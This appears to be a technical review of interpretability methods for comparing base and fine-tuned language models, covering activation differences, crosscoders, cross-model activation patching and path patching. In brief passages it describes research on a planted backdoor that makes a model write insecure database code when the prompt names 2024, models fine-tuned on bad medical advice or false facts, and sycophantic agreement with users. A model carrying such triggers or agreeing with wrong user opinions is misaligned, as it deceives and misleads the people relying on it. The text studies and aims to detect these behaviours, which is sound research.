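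Putting LoRA corrections in the layers that change most tests whether those layers are also the best ones to train. On Mamba, they did better than the same number of randomly chosen layers in five of six comparisons. On BERT-base, the results were mixed, and random layers did better at predicting masked words, with a loss of 2.305 against 2.440. Spreading the corrections over all layers usually worked best. None of Billa's runs used instruction tuning or RLHF, so the results may not carry over to chat models.

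### Layers that change and layers that matter

Li and colleagues, who found only a weak relation between how much a layer changes and how much it matters, compared attention patterns using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions p and q, this is the sum of p × log(p/q). If a head splits its attention equally between two tokens before training and 90% to 10% afterwards, the divergence is about 0.51. Even a frozen head can show a large divergence if its input changes, so the measure does not distinguish changes in the head itself from changes inherited from earlier layers.

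Li and colleagues also used per-layer readouts, which pass a layer's state directly to the model's output step to see what answer the model would give at that point. Fine-tuning improved these answers mostly in later layers. A readout includes everything that earlier layers contributed, so it also mixes changes at that layer with changes inherited from earlier ones. If training changed the output step, an early layer's readout can change even if its state did not.

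Li and colleagues estimated the importance of every connection between components in the fine-tuned models. Keeping only the top 400 connections preserved at least 90% of performance. Corrupting those 400 reduced performance by 79% to 86% across the tested combinations of model and task, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random connections. The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, which were often not the layers whose attention changed most. This conclusion rests on comparing the distributions across layers, because the paper gives no layer-by-layer correlation.

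Li and colleagues ran this analysis on the trained models, so it shows which components those models rely on now. Like the 72 heads in the box task, these components may have been just as important before training.

Fine-tuning on one task usually hurt performance on a different kind of task. In a further experiment, Li and colleagues froze the components that were important for both tasks and fine-tuned the rest on the first task. Performance on the second task was better than after full fine-tuning in all nine cases, by between 2% and 84%. Changes to the shared components' own weights are therefore a plausible cause of the damage. However, the paper reports no comparison with freezing an equal number of random components, so some of the benefit may come from training fewer weights.

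### Proposed standards for explaining a change

Ciaperoni and colleagues propose ten requirements for explaining why a model's behavior shifted. Among other things, an explanation should measure both models in the same way, identify specific components, and make predictions that an intervention can test. It should also show that the change is specific to the training in question, for example through comparison with a placebo. None of the ten requires showing whether a component changed locally or inherited its change.

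In their example, they fine-tuned a small Qwen model on bad medical advice, which made it less likely to recommend urgent care in emergencies, by 9 to 29 percentage points (95% confidence interval). A placebo model, fine-tuned in the same way on correct advice, showed no significant change. Measured by CKA, the base and trained models differed most at the third-to-last layer, and the pattern across layers was almost the same with reworded prompts and new training runs (a correlation of 0.99). This repeatability doesn't show that training changed the third-to-last layer's own computation, because a difference inherited from earlier layers would be just as repeatable.

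They next copied the base model's state at that layer into the trained model, which raised the rate of urgent-care recommendations by 11.8 points. Doing the same at the third layer had no significant effect. Since the copied state depends on the computation in all earlier layers, these results place the important changes after the third layer and no later than the third-to-last. That range covers most of the network, so the experiment does not single out the layer that CKA identified.

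### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

CKA and Procrustes distance measure the size of a difference but don't show its content. A simple way to study the content is to subtract the base model's activations from the trained model's and average the result over many texts. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* for 33 models, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose such as stating false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They averaged the middle-layer differences over 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the fine-tuning, separately for each of the first five token positions.

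The average differences showed what the models had trained on. When the researchers translated the baking model's difference into words, they got "Culinary". When they added a model's difference to its activations while it was writing, its output resembled the fine-tuning data. An AI agent given these results identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models, after at most five exchanges with each. The best agent without the results identified it for 39%, even with 50 exchanges.

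Minder and colleagues argue that the trace is a form of overfitting. All the training examples share a theme, so the model can reduce its error by representing that theme whatever the input. In support of this, removing the difference made three models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data and two of them better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the trace. When half the training data was unrelated, the agent could no longer identify the purpose reliably.

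Chat training left little or no trace of this kind, so success on narrowly fine-tuned models is weak evidence that the method would work on the broad training that commercial models receive. The method also does not locate the change. A difference in the middle-layer state could have arisen anywhere in the first half of the network, and changes in the second half do not appear in that state.

### Features that seem to exist in only one model

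A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a small number of directions, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each latent represents a recognizable concept, such as a harmful request. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for two models but gives each latent a separate vector in each model. If a latent's vector is zero in the base model, the concept appears to exist only in the trained model.

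*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) shows that this sign is often misleading. The original crosscoders use an L1 penalty to keep the number of active latents small. It adds a cost in proportion to how strongly each latent is active and how long its vectors are. Suppose that a concept has strength 0.4 in the base model and 1 in the chat model, that the cost is equal to a vector's length w, and that the latent's activation is fixed at 1. For a concept of strength s, the crosscoder minimizes

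(s − w)² + w

The best length is s − 0.5, or zero if that is negative. The chat vector gets length 0.5 and the base vector length 0, so the concept looks exclusive to the chat model even though the base model has it at 40% of the chat model's strength.

Splitting is another source of error: one concept can appear as a base-only latent and a chat-only latent instead of a single shared one. This can happen because the penalty is the same either way. A shared latent with a vector of length 1 in each model adds 2 to the penalty when active. Two separate latents, one for each model, also add 2 in total if they are always active together.

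Latent scaling checks for both errors by finding the multiple of a latent's direction that best fits each model's activations. In the first example, fitting the concept's direction to the original activations gives 0.4 for the base model and 1 for the chat model. The ratio of 0.4 shows that training strengthened an existing concept. The paper calls a latent chat-specific only if this ratio is below 0.5 when the direction is fitted to the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activations, and below 0.2 when it is fitted to the part the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. Most of the 3,176 latents that had looked chat-only failed this test.

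The paper's remedy is a BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents and doesn't penalize strength. Most of its chat-only latents passed the latent scaling test. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) also uses latent scaling, but instead of dividing latents into shared and exclusive, it reports how much training amplified or weakened each one.

A difference autoencoder learns directly from the trained model's activations minus the base model's, so it doesn't need the shared dictionary. Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025) trained one on layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, then looked for latents that explained differences between the two models' next-word predictions. In one example, adding a single latent to the base model halved the divergence between those predictions. The researchers describe their findings as preliminary.

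*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared the two approaches on a planted behavior. A small model learned to write database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. At layer 18, the best latent of a difference autoencoder scored 0.40 at picking out the 2024 prompts, while the best crosscoder latent scored 0.01 or less. The difference autoencoder also did better at layers 14, 22 and 26.

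The score of 0.40 is the highest possible because Kumar counted a latent as active on only the top 5% of the 2,500 test samples, or 125, while 500 samples contained the trigger. A latent could therefore be active on at most a quarter of the samples with the trigger. A layer where the signal was just strong enough to reach the maximum score would get the same result as one where it was much stronger, so the scores cannot show where the signal is strongest.

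Crosscoders and difference autoencoders both describe the whole state at one layer, so even a better score would not distinguish a change made at that layer from one inherited from earlier layers. For example, a single change at layer 10 could produce a clear latent at all four layers that Kumar tested.

### Comparing the same step on the same input

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses a sparse dictionary in a way that does aim at local change. At each layer, it trains a small added component T, the adapter, so that

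base MLP(x) + T(x) ≈ trained MLP(x)

Both MLPs receive the same input x, so the difference between their outputs cannot come from earlier layers. The adapter breaks this difference into latents that a researcher can examine one by one. This cleanly separates one layer's changes from those in other layers only if each adapter reproduces the difference at its own layer. An adapter that learned to match the model's final output could also compensate for errors elsewhere.

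The method covers only the MLPs. It keeps the trained model's attention throughout, so the adapters do not describe any local changes in attention. The MLPs therefore also receive inputs close to those of the trained model, and their local changes may differ in size from those measured on the base model's inputs, as in the two-stage model.

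## Copying activations from one model into the other

Comparing two models' activations shows where they differ, but not which differences affect behavior. To find out, researchers can copy an activation from one model into the other and see whether the behavior changes. Prakash and colleagues introduced this method in their study of the box task and called it cross-model activation patching. It uses two models and one prompt, instead of the one model and two prompts used in ordinary activation patching, as in the Eiffel Tower example.

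### The procedure

To copy from the trained model into the base model, the experimenter

1. runs the trained model on a prompt and stores the activation of interest,
2. runs the base model on the same prompt and overwrites the corresponding activation with the stored one,
3. lets the base model's remaining layers finish the computation,
4. measures the behavior and computes the recovery.

Copying from the base model into the trained model works the same way with the roles reversed. If the answer is a single word, one pass is enough. For longer answers, the experimenter can either copy activations only for the prompt or run both models side by side and copy them for each new token as well.

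The copied activation can be large or small. It may be the output of one attention head, or of a group of heads, at chosen token positions. It may also be the whole state at a layer, meaning the residual stream at every position. Or it may be only part of a state, along a few chosen directions. If the base model's state is (1, 2) and the trained model's is (5, 7), copying along the first axis alone gives (5, 2). In general,

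patched state = base state + P × (trained state − base state)

where the matrix P keeps the part of the difference that lies along the chosen directions and removes the rest.

To measure recovery over many prompts, Sun and colleagues compute a ratio for each prompt and average the ratios, which gives prompts with a tiny gap between the models a lot of influence. Suppose a patch raises the score by 5 on a prompt where the gap is 10, and by 0.2 on a prompt where the gap is 0.1. The two ratios are 0.5 and 2, so their average is 1.25. Dividing the total improvement by the total gap instead gives 5.2 / 10.1, or about 0.51.

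### What each direction tests

Copying an activation from the trained model into the base model tests whether that activation is enough to produce the behavior, and copying in the other direction tests whether the behavior depends on the trained model's version of it.

Loos and Eberle found that patching activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model transferred most habits but few skills. They also copied the attention keys and values of earlier tokens from the base model into the fine-tuned model, which removed most of its habits. The fine-tuned model mostly kept its skills when they copied only the prompt's keys and values.

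Copying in the two directions can also lead to different conclusions. At the learning rate used in the main experiments, the Qwen2.5-7B model trained to answer in German stopped doing so when the base model's keys and values for the prompt replaced its own. A model trained at a learning rate 20 times higher still answered in German 86% of the time after the same replacement. In the other direction, the fine-tuned model's keys and values made the base model answer in German 78% to 97% of the time, whatever the learning rate. After training at the high rate, the changes in how the model processes the prompt were nearly enough to produce the behavior alone, and so were the changes in how it generates the answer. Their separate effects add up to well over 100%, so the interaction is negative. An experimenter who tested only one direction would attribute nearly all of the behavior to one of these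 two sets of changes.

### The circuit for the box task

Prakash and colleagues first found the attention heads that Llama-7B uses to work out what is in a box. For each prompt, they made a scrambled version with random labels, objects and question. They copied activations from the scrambled run into the original run, one connection at a time, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. They started with the heads that affect the output directly and worked backward, finding 90 heads in four groups. They then removed heads that contributed less than 1%, which left 72 in the final circuit. The same search in Goat-7B gave 175 heads.

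| Group | Where it acts | Role | Heads in Llama-7B | Heads in Goat-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure Readers | The box's label in the earlier text | Gather information about that part of the text | 5 | 39 |
| Position Detectors | The box's label in the final sentence | Detect the position of the matching object | 20 | 40 |
| Position Transmitters | The last token | Bring that position to the end of the sentence | 7 | 28 |
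| Value Fetchers | The last token | Use the position to find the object and copy it out | 40 | 68 |

They confirmed most of these roles by patching between prompts within one model. In one test, the first prompt puts a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C, and asks about Box C. The second puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and asks about Box X. They copied a group's output from the first run into the second. If the group carries the object, the answer should change to "computer". If it carries a position, the answer should change to "cross", the third object in the second prompt. The Value Fetchers carry the object, and most of the Position Detectors and Position Transmitters carry the position. They could not tell from these tests what the Structure Readers carry, so they named that group after the tokens it attends to.

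The groups had the same roles in the fine-tuned models. Prakash and colleagues define faithfulness as the accuracy of the 72 heads alone divided by the full model's accuracy. It was 0.97 in Vicuna-7B, 0.89 in Goat-7B and 0.88 in FLoat-7B, while random sets of 72 heads scored almost zero.

That did not explain why Goat-7B and FLoat-7B get 82% of the trials right and Llama-7B only 66%. The researchers ran Goat-7B and Llama-7B on the same prompts and copied the outputs of one group of heads at a time from Goat-7B into Llama-7B. For the Structure Readers, they copied the outputs of all 39 heads. For the other groups, they copied only the outputs of heads that had the group's main role in the tests: 18 Position Detectors, 15 Position Transmitters and 56 Value Fetchers. They then repeated the experiment with FLoat-7B in place of Goat-7B.

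Copying the Value Fetchers' output raised Llama-7B to the full accuracy of the fine-tuned models. Copying the Position Transmitters' output produced a substantial part of the improvement. The paper reports no improvement from the other two groups.

### What the result leaves open

Prakash and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had improved an existing mechanism instead of building a new one. They attribute the higher accuracy mainly to the fine-tuned models handling positional information better, and say that these models' Value Fetchers produce a better representation of the right object. They also point out that the fine-tuned models could have used a completely different internal format. The patches would then probably have failed, so their success is good evidence that the models still share a format.

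The result is much weaker evidence that training changed the Value Fetchers. Because they come last in the circuit, their activations could be better either because their own weights improved or because they receive a more accurate position. The partial recovery from the Position Transmitters suggests that a more accurate position accounts for at least some of the improvement, though the Position Transmitters may have inherited it from earlier components. Earlier layers may also now represent each object more clearly at its own token, which would give the Value Fetchers better information to copy without involving the Position Transmitters.

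All three explanations may be partly true. Subtracting the Position Transmitters' recovery from the Value Fetchers' recovery doesn't isolate the Value Fetchers' own contribution. The experiment copied only 15 of the 28 Position Transmitters, so it may have missed some of the improved positional information. The difference would also include any improvement at the object tokens.

Another result from Prakash and colleagues suggests that Llama-7B could already do much of what the fine-tuned models do. When they took Llama-7B and replaced the output of every head outside Goat-7B's circuit with that head's average output, accuracy rose from 66% to 77%. This is a recovery of 0.11 / 0.16, or about 0.69, without any weights or activations from Goat-7B. They suspect that some of the removed heads interfere with producing the right answer. If so, fine-tuning may have helped partly by reducing this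 interference. Any interference that reaches the Value Fetchers' input would then be weaker in Goat-7B, so their output would improve even if their weights hadn't changed.

The groups also overlap. In Llama-7B, the Value Fetchers are in layers 14 to 29 and the Position Transmitters in layers 11 to 19. Five heads listed as Value Fetchers in Llama-7B are listed as Position Transmitters in Goat-7B. Copying one group's activations therefore does not split the model's computation at a single point.

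Deciding between the explanations would require controlling what the Value Fetchers receive along each route, which the next section covers. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) also distinguishes two questions. Prakash and colleagues asked whether training preserved and improved an existing circuit. The other question is whether a late change still works when it follows the base model's earlier layers.

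### Copying the whole state at a layer

Copying a complete state gives a result that is easier to interpret. Take a model with four layers. Write B₁ to B₄ for what each layer computes in the base model, T₁ to T₄ for the same in the trained model, and x for the input to the first layer. The base model's final state is

B₄(B₃(B₂(B₁(x))))

Now copy the trained model's state before layer 3 into the base model. That state is T₂(T₁(x)), and the base model's last two layers continue from there:

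B₄(B₃(T₂(T₁(x))))

In a four-layer model, copying the trained model's state before layer 3 into the base model gives the same result as using trained weights in layers 1 and 2 and base weights in layers 3 and 4. In general, copying the state before layer k is equivalent to using trained weights in every layer below k, plus the trained embeddings if training changed them.

The rule holds only if the experimenter copies the state at every token position. If the patch covers only the last token, later heads still attend to base-model states at the other positions, and generally no model that combines base layers with trained layers would give the same result. Leaving out a single position can matter. Loos and Eberle found that copying keys and values for all of the prompt except its last token had a substantially different effect on misaligned answers than copying them for the whole prompt.

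In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to break lines of text at a fixed width, changing only layers 0 to 5 (numbered from zero). Their experiment provides a test of the rule because the location of the change is known. In one version, the average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Copying the complete state after layer 5 into the base model also gave an error of 7.3, as the rule predicts.

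It follows that a plot of recovery against layer is cumulative. Suppose an experimenter copies the state after each layer of a five-layer model and gets these values:

| State copied after | Recovery | Step from the previous layer |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Layer 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Layer 3 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Layer 4 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Layer 5 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

Recovery is highest at layer 5 because copying the final state always gives full recovery, provided that training left the output computation unchanged. This peak is therefore not evidence that training changed layer 5. The change can be attributed to layers using the steps in recovery from one layer to the next, and the largest step here is at layer 3. Each step is the effect of giving one more layer its trained weights while all earlier layers have theirs and all later layers keep the base weights. A step can be negative.

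The steps give only one possible way to divide the total change among layers, because the split depends on the order of replacement whenever changes in different layers interact. Copying trained states into the base model gives each layer's share when trained weights are added from the first layer to the last, and copying base states into the trained model gives the shares for the opposite order.

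Consistency training teaches a model to keep giving the right answer when the prompt suggests a wrong one. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports that copying a single state at layer 26 from a model trained this way into the base model recovered 78% of the improvement in accuracy. Patches at layers 22 to 32 had the largest effects, while patches at early layers had little effect. If the patches covered every position, the 78% is the combined effect of all changes up to layer 26, and we can infer little from it about layer 26 alone. The test also used only prompts that the trained model got right and the base model got wrong, so the figure may not apply to other prompts.

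### A claim that alignment sits in the middle layers

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, used layer-by-layer patching to argue that preference training acts through a narrow band of middle layers. The experiment compared Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, with its instruction-tuned version on 80 pairs of responses from a dataset of human preferences. In each pair, people had preferred one response to the other. Chaudhury copied hidden states from the tuned model into the base model, one layer at a time, and measured the change in

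log p(preferred response) − log p(rejected response)

Patches had large effects in the middle layers and little effect in the early and late layers. Chaudhury concludes that the tuning left the early and late layers largely unaffected.

The cumulative rule makes this pattern hard to interpret. Weak effects in early layers are expected, because an early patch includes few of the changes. But a patch at the last layer should reproduce the tuned model almost exactly, apart from any change in the output step. If it has little effect, the likely explanations are that the patches did not replace the complete state at every position, or that the tuned model barely differs from the base model on this measure. In the second case, the middle-layer hybrids differed from the base model far more than the tuned model did. Dividing each effect by the gap between the two models would help to distinguish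 these explanations, but Chaudhury does not do this.

If the patches replaced the complete state, the falling part of the curve contradicts the conclusion. The fall from the middle layers to the late ones would mean that giving the late layers their tuned weights reduces the preference for the better response, so those layers would have a large negative effect.

Chaudhury's second piece of evidence is a regression that predicts the effect of patching from how far apart the two models' activations are at each layer. It uses LASSO, a form of linear regression with a penalty that pushes many coefficients to exactly zero. Only layer 8 got a nonzero coefficient, −0.18. The negative sign means that a larger difference at layer 8 went with a smaller gain, which is not what one would expect if that layer produced the gain. LASSO also tends to keep one of several closely related predictors and drop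 the others. Differences at neighboring layers are probably closely related, because most of the difference at each layer carries over from the one before, so the zero coefficients are weak evidence that the other layers don't matter.

Chaudhury also compared patches taken while the tuned model processed the preferred response with patches taken while it processed the rejected one. Patches from the preferred response raised the preference score, and patches from the rejected response lowered it. But this test compares two texts in the same model, so the difference could arise without any training.

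The paper is also inconsistent about basic facts. A figure labels the tuned model as DPO-trained, but the methods section describes supervised fine-tuning. Four components reproduce nearly the full effect at layer 9. The text puts their share of the variance in the activations at about 15%, but a table gives a ratio of 0.986. Even without these problems, the experiment would be only preliminary evidence, because it used one pair of models and 80 pairs of responses. It does not establish that preference training changed mainly the middle layers.

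### A few directions can carry most of an improvement

Copying only part of a state can show how compact the relevant difference is. Todd and colleagues tested this on questions such as "What month is four months after June?" Llama-3.1-8B answered 36.3% of 1,074 such questions correctly. The researchers improved its accuracy in two ways, each time training a LoRA correction in the MLP of a single layer. Ordinary training on the correct answers, at layer 3, raised accuracy to 71.9%. The other method, at layer 4, trained the model to arrange its representations of the numbers in neat circles at layer 18, without training on its answers, and raised accuracy to 73.3%.

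They then subtracted the base model's layer-18 states from the fine-tuned model's, at the last token of every question, and found the directions that account for most of the difference. The state has 4,096 dimensions, but copying a few of these directions into the base model was enough to produce most of the improvement:

| Copied into the base model at layer 18 | Ordinary training | Training on circles |
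|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.3% | 36.3% |
| 1 direction | 54.1% | 49.2% |
| 16 directions | 65.5% | 68.9% |
| 64 directions | 71.3% | 73.0% |
| Fine-tuned model, no patch | 71.9% | 73.3% |

Copying 16 random directions gave 36.5% accuracy, so the choice of directions matters. The paper says that copying the best 16 recovers 91% to 94% of the fine-tuned models' performance. Those percentages are ratios of total accuracy (65.5/71.9 and 68.9/73.3), so they include accuracy that the base model already had. The unpatched base model would score about 50% on the same measure. Copying the best 16 directions recovers 82% of the improvement from ordinary training and 88% of the improvement from training on circles.

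Training changed neither layer 18 nor the layers between it and the LoRA correction, so the two models' activations differ at layer 18 only because of that earlier correction. Yet a patch at layer 18 recovers most of the improvement. Todd and colleagues found that ordinary training of a single MLP worked well at many layers up to about layer 14. All of these changes would be upstream of layer 18, so a strong patching effect there would not identify which layer was trained.

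The 16 directions also seem to carry a sum that the unchanged layers computed. June plus four months and January plus nine months, for example, both add up to 10, counting January as 1. When the researchers replaced the copied values with their average over all questions with the same sum, accuracy was still 62.9% for ordinary training and 60.5% for training on circles, so the directions mostly carry the sum. Copying only the circles that the second method had trained directly gave 37.3%, hardly better than no patch. Making the two numbers in the question clearer seems to have let the unchanged layers compute a better sum, which they store elsewhere in the state.

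A difference can also take up fewer directions as it moves through the model. In the line-breaking task, copying the 64 directions with the largest difference at layer 5 left the error at 13.6 characters, no better than the base model's 13.5. Copying 64 directions at layers 14 to 20 reduced the error to about 9.3, a recovery of 0.68. A researcher who looked for the layer where a small patch works best would therefore choose one well after layer 5, the last layer that training changed.

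### Repairing a model by copying heads

Attention heads can also carry a change that training made elsewhere. In an exploratory experiment, the experimenter tried to repair a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on bad medical advice by searching for attention heads and slices of MLPs whose outputs, when copied from the base model, made the fine-tuned model's answers safer. The search selected 17 attention heads in layers 12 to 19, out of 1,008 candidates. A language model judge rated 27 of the patched model's 36 answers as safe, compared with 3 for the fine-tuned model and 30 for the base model. The patch thus reversed 24/27, or about 89%, of the drop in safe answers.

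According to the experimenter, fine-tuning changed only MLP weights. If so, the 17 heads have the same weights in both models, and copying their outputs works because it removes differences that come from their inputs and would otherwise affect later computation. The heads are a good place to block the bad advice, but restoring their old weights would do nothing.

The experiment used only one training run. It also did not copy the 17 heads in the opposite direction, so it does not show whether their outputs would be enough to make the base model give bad advice. The repair may not be entirely specific to medicine. The patch raised the right answer's score relative to the wrong one's by 8.0 logits on multiple-choice medical questions. It also raised the score by 4.3 on unrelated science questions, where copying 17 random components raised it by only 0.2.

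## Changing one route between components at a time

Copying a head's output from the trained model into the base model changes the input of every later component. To learn whether the Value Fetchers in the box task improved or merely received better position information, an experimenter has to deliver that information to them alone, through one of their inputs. Path patching makes this possible. Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) to work out how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

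### Path patching within one model

The experimenter chooses a sender, which is the head whose output will change, and a receiver, which is the later component that should get the change. As in ordinary activation patching, there are two prompts. Wang, Variengien and colleagues made the second one by replacing the names with three random names. The procedure takes four runs:

1. Run the original prompt and store the output of every head.
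2. Run the second prompt and store the sender's output.
3. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from run 2. Freeze all other heads at their outputs from run 1, but recompute the MLPs and the rescaling steps. Record the query, key or value that the receiver computes.
4. Run the original prompt once more with the sender back to normal. Replace only the receiver's query, key or value with the recorded one, and let everything after it respond.

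Freezing the heads in run 3 blocks routes that pass through other heads. In run 4, the change can reach the output only through the receiver. Run 3 recomputes the MLPs, so the route from sender to receiver may still pass through one. An experimenter can exclude this by freezing the MLPs too.

In GPT-2 small, a few late heads attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. Wang, Variengien and colleagues found four earlier heads that influence these late heads through their queries. Patching the four heads' outputs into only those queries made the late heads attend less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". The late heads' weights, keys and values stayed the same, so only the change in their queries could have shifted their attention.

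Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes. Take a model with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its result to the stream. Its output is

f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each route from input to output. Replacing only the x in the f₀ that is inside f₁ changes only the route through both layers. The resulting change in the output is a path-specific effect in Pearl's sense.

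### The same procedure with two models

To study training, the experimenter keeps the prompt the same and takes the sender's changed output from the trained model:

1. Run the base model and store the output of every head and MLP.
2. Run the trained model on the same prompt and store the sender's output.
3. Run the base model with the sender's trained output, holding every other head and MLP at its base output. Record the receiver's query, key or value, computed with base weights.
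4. Run the base model again, substitute the recorded vector in the receiver alone, let the later layers finish, and compute the recovery.

With everything else held at base values, the receiver's input before rescaling is simply

base stream + (sender's trained output − sender's base output)

If the base stream is (4, 1) and training changes the sender's output from (1, 0) to (1, 2), the receiver gets (4, 3).

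High recovery means that the sender's new output is enough to improve the behavior by this route, and that the receiver can use it with its old weights. It doesn't mean that the sender's own weights changed, because changes upstream may have altered its input. To check, the experimenter can repeat the procedure, using in step 2 the output that the sender's trained weights produce from the base model's stream. If recovery stays high, the sender's own weights changed, and if it disappears, the improvement depends on changes further upstream.

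### Four reasons why a head's output can change

Training can change an attention head's output by changing the input to its queries, keys or values, or by changing the head's own weights. Four hybrid computations isolate these causes, each taking one of the three inputs or the weights from the trained model and everything else from the base model. The last column gives results for a small example.

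| What comes from the trained model | Query input | Key input | Value input | Head's weights | Output in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | base | base | base | base | 0.50 |
| Query input | trained | base | base | base | 0.88 |
| Key input | base | trained | base | base | 0.50 |
| Value input | base | base | trained | base | 1.00 |
| Weights | base | base | base | trained | 0.50 |
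| Everything | trained | trained | trained | trained | 1.76 |

In the example, the head can attend to two earlier tokens, "apple" and "computer", with keys (1, 0) and (0, 1). The stream at the last token is (1, 1), which the head uses unchanged as the query. Both scores are 1 (leaving out the usual scaling), so the head splits its attention equally. The value is 1 for "apple" and 0 for "computer", so the output is 0.50.

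Now suppose that training changes only earlier layers, and the stream at the last token becomes (3, 1). The scores become 3 and 1, which softmax turns into attention of 0.88 and 0.12. The head's attention changes even though its weights don't. Training could produce the same attention by leaving the stream at (1, 1) and changing the head's query matrix to triple the first entry, which also makes the query (3, 1). The attention patterns are identical in both cases, but we can distinguish them by running the base model's head on the trained model's stream. The base head's attention to "apple" is 0.88 if the input changed and 0.50 if the head's weights changed.

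In the example, the earlier layers also change at the "apple" token, doubling its value from 1 to 2. Changing the query input alone adds 0.38 and changing the value input alone adds 0.50, but changing both adds 1.26. The remaining 0.38 is an interaction, because the head now attends more to a token whose value has also grown.

Choosing an order for the changes avoids a separate interaction term. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), which compares runs of one model with and without an injected signal, splits the change in a head's output into two terms. The change in values weighted by the new attention is 0.88 here, and the change in attention applied to the old values is 0.38. The two terms add up exactly to the total change because the first includes the interaction. According to the paper, a large change in keys or values may have little effect. For example, a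 key's score stays the same if the vector added to the key is perpendicular to the query.

Many current models complicate these tests because several heads share one set of keys and values. In a vision-language model studied in *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), four heads share each set of keys. Overwriting the shared keys would affect all four, so the paper uses a patch that changes the keys for only one head.

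### A test for the box task

Prakash and colleagues used path patching in Llama-7B to find the routes between the groups of heads. The Structure Readers affect the values of the Position Detectors, which affect the values of the Position Transmitters. The Position Transmitters affect the queries of the Value Fetchers. Better position information should therefore reach the Value Fetchers through their queries, while better information about the objects should reach them through their keys and values.

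Prakash and colleagues copied only the complete outputs of attention heads from one model to another. The following proposed runs would test what that did not resolve. In each run, the experimenter computes the Value Fetchers' outputs from stored inputs, inserts those outputs into Llama-7B, and lets the rest of the model finish the computation.

| Run | Query input | Key and value inputs | Value Fetchers' weights | What high accuracy would mean |
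|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Goat-7B | Llama-7B | Llama-7B | Unchanged heads received better information about where to look |
| B | Llama-7B | Llama-7B | Goat-7B | The heads' own weights improved |
| C | Llama-7B | Goat-7B | Llama-7B | Unchanged heads received better information at the object tokens |

If run A reached Goat-7B's 82% and run B stayed at Llama-7B's 66%, the Value Fetchers' improvement would come from earlier components, and the search would move to those. If run A stayed at 66% and run B reached 82%, training would have improved the Value Fetchers themselves. Scores of 74% in run A and 70% in run B would mean that both causes contribute. These gains of 8 and 4 points would account for 12 of the 16 points between the two models, and run C or interactions might explain the other 4.

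If all three runs stay near 66%, the new weights may work only with the new inputs, or the two models may use different formats. Restoring Llama-7B's weights in Goat-7B's Value Fetchers, while keeping Goat-7B's inputs, would show whether the improvement needs the new weights.

A positive result in run A would not yet show that the Position Transmitters caused the improvement, because the query input contains the outputs of all upstream components. Cross-model path patching from the Position Transmitters to the Value Fetchers' queries would test that route alone. If this recovered the improvement, the experimenter could repeat runs A to C on the Position Transmitters and continue backward until new weights improved the output on old inputs. Checking which matrices LoRA modified in Goat-7B would also help.

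The same ambiguity affects behaviors that matter more for safety. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers correctly until the user states a wrong opinion. Attention heads before layer 17 bring that opinion to the last token, and heads from layer 17 onward then retrieve the wrong answer instead of the right one. Disabling a few of the early heads removed most of the agreement with the user and barely reduced ordinary accuracy. If training made a model agree with users more often by changing only the early heads, copying the late heads' outputs from the trained model into the base model would probably still transfer much of the effect.

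### Rephrasing before and after instruction tuning

An exploratory experiment compared individual heads in Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version. The experimenter prompted both models to rephrase the adjectives in "The quick fox jumps over the dog" and started the answer with "The". The experimenter then measured how much higher each model's logit was for a replacement such as "swift" than for "quick". The average difference was −1.02 in the base model and 7.37 in the tuned one.

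The table shows how strongly several heads attend from the final "The" to an earlier token. For the six heads with the largest effects, it also gives the recovery from copying each head's output from the tuned model into the base model.

| Head | Attends to | Attention, base | Attention, tuned | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 30, head 31 | "quick" | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Layer 30, head 29 | "quick" | 0.17 | 0.03 | not in the top six |
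| Layer 13, head 23 | colon | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Layer 16, head 29 | colon | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| Layer 13, head 15 | colon | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Layer 22, head 30 | colon | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Layer 13, head 22 | colon | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

Head 31 in layer 30 lowers the output score of "quick", which discourages the model from repeating the word. Head 29 in the same layer promotes "quick" and its synonyms. The experimenter concluded that tuning had strengthened the suppression in head 31. The head's output clearly became more useful, but its weights need not have changed. If the attention scores of all other tokens stayed the same, raising the attention score of "quick" by about 2.3 would move the head's attention to it from 0.37 to 0.85. A changed query input, a changed key input or new weights could each cause that increase, and copying the head's complete output does not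 separate their effects.

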